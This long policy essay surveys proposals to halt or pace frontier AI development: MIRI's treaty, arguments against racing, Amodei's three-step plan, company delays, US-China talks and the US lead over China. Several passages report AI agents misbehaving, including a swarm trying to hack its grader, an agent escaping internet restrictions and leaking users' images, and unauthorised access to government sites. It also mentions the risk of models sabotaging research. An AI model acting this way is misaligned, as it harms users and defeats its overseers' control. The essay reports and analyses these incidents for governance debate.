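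Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, a gain that would ordinarily take roughly two years. Another such discovery could undermine a treaty with little warning. A method that didn't rely on today's deep learning might need so few chips that tracking chips would be useless.

A government that waited to halt AI development until AI was visibly dangerous might act only after a dangerous model had been trained, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Waiting would also let chips spread to more places and give governments time to build secret data centres.

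Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control how it is used as well as ban training, which means monitoring the everyday use of chips much more closely. This applies especially to AI that can do much of the work of AI research, because it could find the better methods that the treaty is meant to prevent. According to the draft, existing models weren't obviously capable of that when it was written.

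This assumption has quickly become doubtful. Rendall and colleagues think the role of coding agents may already be an early stage of recursive self-improvement. If so, the case for stopping soon is stronger, but this treaty would be less effective because it leaves existing models running. A treaty written today would need stricter rules on how people use those models.

### Why racing might hurt the racers

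A halt is easier to negotiate if each country believes that racing would harm its own interests. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make that case in *Against racing to AGI*. For the sake of argument, they accept much of what supporters of racing believe, including that AGI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. They then give three arguments that a race is worse for the racers than its supporters think.

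Supporters of a halt first argue that a race increases several risks, and that alignment would remove only one of them. Even if AI did what its owners wanted, a small group could use it to seize power, or a frightened rival could start a war to stop the winner. Rapid disruption could also cause societies to collapse, or people could gradually hand so much over to AI that they lost control even if no system disobeyed them. For illustration, five independent risks of 5 percent each would make the chance of at least one catastrophe about 23 percent, though the real risks are probably not fully independent.

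The second argument is that politics takes time. Preventing a war over AGI, or stopping competition from pushing people aside, requires laws, public debate and agreements between governments. Better AI may help people deliberate, but it can't make parliaments or rival governments trust decisions they haven't had time to consider. Those racing to build AGI also have reason to keep their work secret, which makes public debate harder.

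The third argument is against relying on safety research to make a race safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as their AI is no more capable than the most capable system they know how to handle. Tests can show that they are about to exceed that limit, but this helps only if they can stop. A racing company may learn that its next model is dangerous and release it anyway. Much safety research consists of such tests, so a race makes that research less useful.

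A race also shortens the time that researchers have with each generation of models. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to study a model, or to use it as a research assistant, before a stronger one replaces it. This partly answers people who say that alignment research needs better models, because researchers would still benefit from having longer with each one. The argument is weaker if progress depends mostly on reaching the next model, and it includes no estimate of how much time with each model matters compared with access to better ones.

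They assign points to four outcomes to show how their arguments change a country's choice. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each row below shows the payoffs to one country.

| After each step of the argument | Neither races | Only this country races | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting view of racing's supporters | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The three arguments about risk | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
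| Doubts that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The three arguments change only one number, and a country would still do better by racing whatever its rival did. Doubts about domination remove the gain from racing while the rival holds back, though racing is still never worse than holding back. A country does better by holding back only in the last row, and only if it expects its rival to do the same. The case against racing therefore depends heavily on whether cooperation is possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but they think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because one country is more likely to race if the other decides to. They also note that extinction might be worse than domination by a rival. In that case, a race between the two countries could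 be the worst outcome in the table, and holding back could make sense even against a racing rival.

In October 2026 they developed the argument with Matthew Rendall. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers for a country that races. It could lose to its rival, it could provoke a war, or everyone could lose control to the AI. Arms races have always involved the first two dangers, but AI would make war more likely in some new ways. Governments can count missiles, but they can't easily measure an AI system's abilities, so two countries could go to war, each believing it would win. A race might also push governments to automate nuclear decisions, and could turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war.

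The third danger comes from racing itself, whoever is ahead. A race diverts time and money from safety and makes it harder for the United States and China to work on it together. It also gives more influence to whoever is least cautious, since one careless developer could cause a disaster that all the others had avoided. Rendall and colleagues apply this to Aschenbrenner's plan to gain a lead and then use part of it to work on alignment. The plan assumes that China wouldn't attack first, and that an American government that had raced to get ahead would then choose to slow down. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

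These authors oppose racing but don't conclude that the world should adopt a treaty like MIRI's. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, whatever limits governments set on capabilities. They put more hope in shared safety research. They note that during the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want the Soviets to lose control of their weapons. This is close to the hope that a solution to AI safety would spread to every developer.

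### Objections to the treaty

A ban on research could put off even people who fear superintelligence. Under the draft, governments would forbid people to publish, teach or fund certain ideas, and would keep track of where former AI researchers work. Scher and colleagues also suggest that countries might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to stop progress.

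Supporters of a halt cite precedents as part of their answer to the charge that it would be illiberal. Since 1946, American law has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, and until 1996 the United States restricted some cryptography as a military technology. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar agreed voluntarily to avoid some dangerous experiments with DNA. These examples show that governments and scientists can restrict research, but not that doing so is compatible with free speech. The American government dropped a 1979 case that might have settled whether its nuclear secrecy rule is constitutional.

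The paper also argues that carrying on would threaten freedom more than the treaty would. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps ten people or fewer could hold more power than anyone in history. This is a serious point, but it assumes that somebody could control a superintelligence, which the paper considers unlikely in the near future. It is also less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is a long way off, and who would therefore see the treaty as bringing surveillance now in return for protection against a distant danger.

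The ban is also hard to define. It would cover methods that "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and honest experts could easily disagree about which methods qualify. The draft's definition of AI is so wide that it might include spellcheckers, a concern the proposal acknowledges. The proposal would leave the boundary to the technical body, which would answer researchers' questions and adjust the rules, much as American officials decide which nuclear information is secret. That is more practical than writing a perfect definition in advance. But the body's members would represent rival countries, and either the United States or China could veto their decisions, so a dispute about a research method could easily become one about which country was gaining an advantage.

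Another objection is that the treaty would stop useful safety work. Alignment research often makes products better, so some of it might fall under the ban. Researchers would also have no new frontier models to study, even though methods that work on today's systems may fail on stronger ones. The draft's exemption for safety evaluations would help, and researchers could still examine existing models, which nobody fully understands. But the draft gives little guidance on whether the technical body should authorise, delay or forbid an alignment method that also made models much more capable. Supporters of a halt accept slower safety research as long as capability research slows much more.

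The simplest objection to a global halt is that no government will agree to one. Scher and colleagues concede that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. They drafted an agreement so that leaders would have one ready if that changed. MIRI adds that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a near miss or a surge of public concern.

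It also describes how the two countries might get there gradually. They would begin by promising not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, and by tracking the chips within their own borders. Next they would set up direct lines between officials and warn each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after that. The early steps would be useful even if no treaty followed, and they would require much less of either government than a ban.

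Greater concern about AI might not lead to a halt. Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understood superintelligence to want to prevent it, whereas Aschenbrenner expected them to want it more. To support a halt, leaders would have to be convinced both that superintelligence is possible and that their own country couldn't control it, because a leader who believed only the first would have more reason to race.

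## The case for slowing the frontier and using the time for safety

Many people inside the AI companies want the companies to slow capability research without halting it, and to use the extra time for safety work. Suppose researchers need four more years to learn how to control a dangerous kind of system, and developers will be able to build it in three. Slowing capability research to three-quarters of its present speed would stretch the three years to four, and nobody would have to stop. Moving people and compute from capability research to safety research would slow the first and speed up the second.

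If frontier development slowed, researchers would keep getting new models to study, and the world would give up less of AI's economic benefit than in a halt. But a company that slows down alone runs the same risk of being overtaken as one that pauses alone.

### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies addressed that problem in a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support international work on the technology and governance needed to pace AI development once AI does much of that development. They wanted the means of slowing down to exist before anyone needed them, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

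The signatories believe, as is common among the leading companies, that AI may soon be able to do AI research by itself. They say it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but that there is a real risk that capabilities would grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Governments and companies might then need more time. They can't get it at present, because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone together.

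The signatories include people who run capability research and people who work on AI safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said more modestly that he signed because the statement helps to create common knowledge that the industry may need ways to coordinate. An executive who privately favours slowing down can't rely on rivals sharing that view in private, but can point to their signatures.

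Anthropic had taken a similar position in June. Fortune (2026) reported that the company supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed "to stop under the same conditions". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that the company cited the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model.

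The employees did not say what pacing would involve. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, a reply to their statement from the think tank Institute for Progress, objects that the term is vague enough to cover many different policies. The institute also warns against slowing AI lightly, because this would delay benefits such as faster economic growth. It still favours some preparation, partly because it fears that sudden disruption could provoke a political backlash and badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes one form of preparation that requires no slowdown. Frontier companies would publish information about how far they have automated their own research, so that outsiders can study the trend.

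### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei published the plan that most people now associate with pacing. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because he couldn't see what anyone would do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Amodei compares studying their alignment problems to studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers want to understand, so he thinks time spent studying them would be much more useful.

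This argument alone doesn't explain why companies should slow down now. If better models make better research subjects, next year's should be even more useful, and a researcher might prefer to get them sooner. Amodei gives two recent developments as reasons for urgency.

One is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Amodei writes that since about the summer of 2026, AI has been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it is getting better at building the next generation of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), he compared people at the frontier companies to managers with AI employees. If the companies automate the whole research process, he expects people to become more like the board of a company made up entirely of AIs,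 relying on explanations the AIs write. He put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent, which he called a personal guess.

The other is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident in July. The intruders were a swarm of about a thousand AI agents, according to Kokotajlo. Amodei writes that some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and that the swarm tried to hack the system grading its performance. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

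That forecast goes well beyond what happened. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and defenders will also have better AI in a year. The incident better supports the narrower claim that a leading company can lose track of a large group of its own agents during an ordinary test. Amodei adds that other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less serious incidents. He wants every frontier company to act as if the July incident had been its own.

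His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as the testing organisation METR, continuing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess how well the company has aligned its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
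3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments as far as they can, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks, which is a precedent for the first step. An outside tester who receives a finished model learns little about how the company trained it or what its staff use it for. An evaluator inside the company can examine the training process and notice a problem months before the public sees the model. Amodei considers this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to it immediately, and he called on governments to require it of the company's rivals.

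The second step raises a competition law problem, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Constantin (*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a waiver from American antitrust rules, and that Europe has nobody the companies could ask for one.

Amodei mainly argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment, whereas MIRI wants governments to prepare for a halt that could last decades. The two positions rest on different views of the problem. A year or two could help a lot if alignment mostly requires careful engineering on existing models, but much less if researchers still lack some basic insight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the follow-up he published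 on 30 November, Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he accepts that careful work prevents most problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts the same of future ones without arguing for it.

### Rules that could bind American companies

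A week after the employees' statement, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which describes four ways the American government could slow the country's AI companies. The team worked out these options in "the better part of a week". They think the government could impose some form of pacing immediately, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

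The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap until the government has rules that would let training resume.

A second option would divide each company's compute. For example, at least 70 percent would have to go to serving outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for everything else. This should hurt companies less than a halt in one respect, because they could sell much of the compute they no longer used for research. But safety and capability research overlap, and a company could easily label capability work as safety research. The proposal would therefore require companies to publish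 all the code and results from their safety compute, with few exceptions, so a company that used it for secret capability work would have to hand the results to its competitors. Independent auditors would check how companies used their compute, and the government would measure the models' abilities and adjust the percentages.

Larsen and Dean, two members of the same group, later proposed a 15 percent cap on compute for capability research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they roughly estimate that the cap would delay runaway self-improvement by a year. They think this would probably not be enough unless a lasting agreement followed.

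Another option, aimed more directly at recursive self-improvement, is for companies to wait some time after a model finishes training, perhaps nine months, before using it to automate AI research. This would slow the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its aims, and people could use the delay to look for signs of either.

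Lifland and colleagues prefer a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors would judge how dangerous each company's activities were, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. That figure is only an example, but it is alarming, since it adds up to about 11 percent a year. The advantage is that companies could choose how to stay under the limit. They might agree to use safer methods that were ten times less efficient, and they could move faster whenever they had strong evidence of safety. But nobody knows how to measure existential risk precisely, and Lifland and colleagues concede that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse such a subjective standard.

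They would introduce the options roughly in order, starting with the easiest, and would choose either the division of compute or the delay on new models. They respond to the worry about China by arguing that Chinese companies benefit from American progress by distilling American models and stealing models and methods. If American companies slowed down, there would be less to copy.

The longer-term aim is an international agreement. In *AI 2040*, published shortly before, Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. In that scenario, governments reach an international deal before they regulate seriously at home. The August proposals start with domestic regulation instead, because a country can regulate its own companies without waiting for others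 to agree.

### Why critics distrust the plan

When Amodei published his three steps, the only firm commitment was to embedded evaluators, and it bound only Anthropic. Everything else depended on rivals and governments that had made no commitments. Evaluators can report that a company is moving too fast, but they can't make it slow down.

Amodei replies that good practices spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. In an early example, Altman said within hours of the September essay that OpenAI would match the commitment to evaluators. Amodei admits that a company has more influence on others when it is ahead, and also that being ahead accelerates the field. Anthropic therefore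 encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence while encouraging them to be careful. Mowshowitz doubts that this trade-off is a good one. If the careful practices are inadequate, as he believes, the world is worse off.

Rivals also risk little by endorsing a slowdown that will happen only if everyone joins. Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all backed Amodei within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman did acknowledge the shift towards safety would have a downside, and said it was worth accepting. But Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, warned that other forces were still pushing the industry to speed up. The Information's *OpenAI’s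 ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes Altman taking his staff through three pacing proposals, and predicts that he will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

Endorsements of limits can be useful even when they are easy to make. A chief executive who has publicly called for limits will find it more awkward to lobby against them, and a legislator can quote the endorsement back. But such endorsements are evidence of what companies would accept from a government, and only weak evidence of what they would do voluntarily.

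Critics also question the motives of company leaders. After Anthropic's call in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself, because a company that leads the market has an obvious interest in rules that preserve the existing order.

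Amodei's later proposals partly address Karpf's objection. He wants outside testers to be able to block a company from training a model as well as from releasing it. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter ones, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every regulation. A company looking only for protection would probably ask for the opposite on all three points. But the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would spare small firms but could slow a challenger just as it caught up with Anthropic. Karpf's objection is also weaker against the AI Futures proposals, under which the government would set the limits and independent auditors would check them.

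### Did the companies slow down?

There was little public sign of a slowdown in the weeks after the September essay. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave Fable 5.2 the highest score yet on its combined index of capabilities, above the earlier trend. Both companies had probably done much of the work before September, so the releases are weaker evidence of bad faith than they seem. But they do show that companies can agree in principle to slow down without delaying a product.

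The first clear restraint came on 30 November, when Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay, and that the company wanted to improve its security and the alignment of its models (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) called the measures an experiment with "new speed limits". Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Parekh, releases will resume when the company has better software for detecting misuse.

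Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who had already moved from the teams that improve its models. They include several of its most senior leaders in capability research. This may be the most useful of the changes, because a delay only helps if people use the time to work on safety.

Anthropic's waiting period drew the most criticism of any measure. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and Lifland and colleagues had suggested nine months. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks the race should stop altogether, could hardly believe how short the 14-day wait was. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing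 to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. He supposes that recursive self-improvement might need six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

Amodei presents the 14 days as a small first step, and says that even six weeks matters when the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Anyone who accepts his premise that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable" will judge the delay against what competitors are doing, while Häggström judges it against the time that safety would require. By that standard, nothing Anthropic has done alone comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks is needed, so his case still depends on other companies and governments.

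Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news of its six-week delay, less than two weeks after the company had raised $81 billion in a record share offering. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, whom the company had once counted as its closest allies. A sceptic could read the rise as a sign that the delay was good publicity. But it also weakens the usual excuse for racing, that investors will punish a company that slows down. If they don't punish a six-week delay, companies may have more room for restraint than their leaders have said.

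Within hours, OpenAI published its own proposal, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limit could rise as people gain confidence in safety measures and as "human capabilities grow". Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Unlike Amodei's speed limits, this ceiling would restrict how capable AI may become, however slowly it gets there.

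OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the score is hard to compare between companies and misses much of what models gain by reasoning step by step. The proposal had no means of enforcement and no role for governments, according to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

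OpenAI also disclosed that in September it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable model, even though pausing hurt its competitive position. It did so after a series of incidents. In one, an agent working on a search task found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and reached a public chatbot service, and users' images leaked as a result. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites. Both companies have now held back for a few weeks without any agreement between them, although OpenAI did so only after these incidents.

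### Washington, Beijing and the public

The later steps of Amodei's plan need governments, and the American government has shown little interest in slowing AI development. On 29 September, President Trump met technology industry leaders at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Amodei notes that it encouraged something like embedded evaluators across the industry, so his first step has at least gained official approval, though a company could ignore the accord without breaking the law.

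Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, held three summits in 2026. In Beijing in May, they discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In Washington on 25 September, they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They would also discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. Trump said he would leave American regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

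A channel of this kind could still be valuable. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning from Washington could prevent a crisis. But the channel would not slow the development of the systems that might cause such an accident.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without going into what the word meant, and that Trump said the subject interested them both. On the same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).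 EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports China's stated position that the two countries should address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control. That position is more favorable to an agreement than Trump's, but a country can support cooperation on safety without slowing down.

Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Amodei's third step calls for this combination of safety talks and firm export controls. He thinks the controls protect the American lead that makes a slowdown feasible. Chinese leaders could reasonably wonder whether a country that restricts their access to chips while proposing a slowdown mainly wants to stay ahead, and a state-backed newspaper had already made that criticism of his September essay.

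By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law. Senator Adam Schiff's proposal would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

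Legislators who want to slow AI have public opinion on their side. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) adds that majorities in every party and age group chose "too fast". People have many reasons for that answer, including jobs, inequality and data centres' electricity use. A law that protected jobs or cut electricity use might give alignment researchers very little extra time.

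## Whether a pause by one country would hand the lead to another

The first premise of the case for safety research is that a country that pauses does not stop the others. Whether it would also give up its lead, as many people conclude, depends on how far ahead it is and how fast its rival could move without it. In practice, the country is the United States and the rival is China. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

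### How far behind China is

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score on its combined index and calculates how long ago the best American score was no higher. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

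The data behind that average stop in December 2025, and later estimates disagree. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. Using preliminary scores, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated that it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that the gap "has closed almost completely".

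Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched American models two months old. CAISI included some tests that developers could not see in advance, and found that V4 Pro performed like a model eight months old. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a well-known set of science questions, close to the 96 percent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private test of software engineering, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and strong models all score near the top of an easy one.

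The gap also varies by field. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated cyberattack, while the best American models completed 28.5. But according to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute had found that open-weight models were catching up in this field, from six to ten months behind through most of 2025 to four to seven months behind.

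All these figures compare released models, but a pause would start from whatever the companies had already built. Anthropic's staff were using a version of its Mythos Preview model on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The real American lead is therefore probably somewhat longer than the measured one, unless Chinese companies keep their models unreleased for as long. Seven months is still a reasonable middle figure, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses it to consider what each country would want from a treaty.

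### What the lead rests on

America's main advantage is chips. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one or two years. He attributes the best-known Chinese models mainly to American chips that companies stockpiled before the export controls or smuggled in afterwards.

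The United States has no comparable advantage in talent. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. American laboratories have also adopted techniques that Chinese researchers invented. China would keep making progress if American companies stopped.

But a follower has an easier job than a leader because it can see which approaches worked and skip many that didn't. Alexander thinks that most advances in method soon pass from one country to the other, through publication or theft. If chips alone would put China one or two years behind and the measured gap is about seven months, copying is an obvious possible explanation for the difference, although good Chinese engineering would have the same effect.

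### How much China depends on copying

If China advances partly by copying the United States, an American pause would slow China too, as Lifland and colleagues argue. Most of the evidence on whether China advances this way concerns distillation.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how distillation works. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models further. A team pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it repeatedly. But distillation cannot reproduce everything the stronger model can do, and the team still needs chips. The same researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers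 waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

American officials believe this dependence is already deep. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly got round regional blocks by using a grey market of proxies and sharing bulk subscriptions among their developers. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work and say it greatly shortens development and cuts its cost.

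An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The advisory is good evidence that copying is common, but weak evidence of how much it improves the models. The agencies don't estimate how good any of the models would have been without it. Some of their details also fit badly with the release dates. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, eight months after R1 appeared. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Anthropic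 launched Fable 5, so that data could hardly have affected more than the last stages of training. The cases Reuters describes mostly involve training smaller, cheaper models rather than frontier models.

One could learn more by watching what happens when American companies make copying harder. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again, says these companies are now doing so, which forces followers to rely more on their own methods and computing power. By early December, no Chinese model remained in the top ten of a leading index. The best, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. This would be expected if copying mattered a great deal, but the index had switched to harder and more private tests in October, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old version. American chip controls were also having an effect,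 and nobody can yet separate these causes.

### How long a seven-month lead would last

How long a pause by the United States would take to erase its lead depends on how much China slows without a leader to follow. Suppose the United States halts with a lead of seven months and China continues at a fraction *f* of its present speed. China then draws level after 7/*f* months, which is seven months at full speed and 14 at half speed.

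The table shows the American lead after pauses of different lengths, in months of progress at today's pace. A negative number means China is ahead.

| China's speed on its own | Months until China draws level | Lead after a 6-month pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 7 | 1 | −5 | −17 |
| Half | 14 | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| Quarter | 28 | 5.5 | 4 | 1 |

The United States could pause for six months and stay ahead in every row, though only just in the first. For a one-year pause, the result depends on *f*. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment. The United States could halt alone for one year and keep its lead only if China kept less than about 58 percent of its speed, and for two years only if China kept less than 29 percent. A ten-year halt would require China to keep less than 6 percent, which is not believable for a country with dozens of capable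 laboratories.

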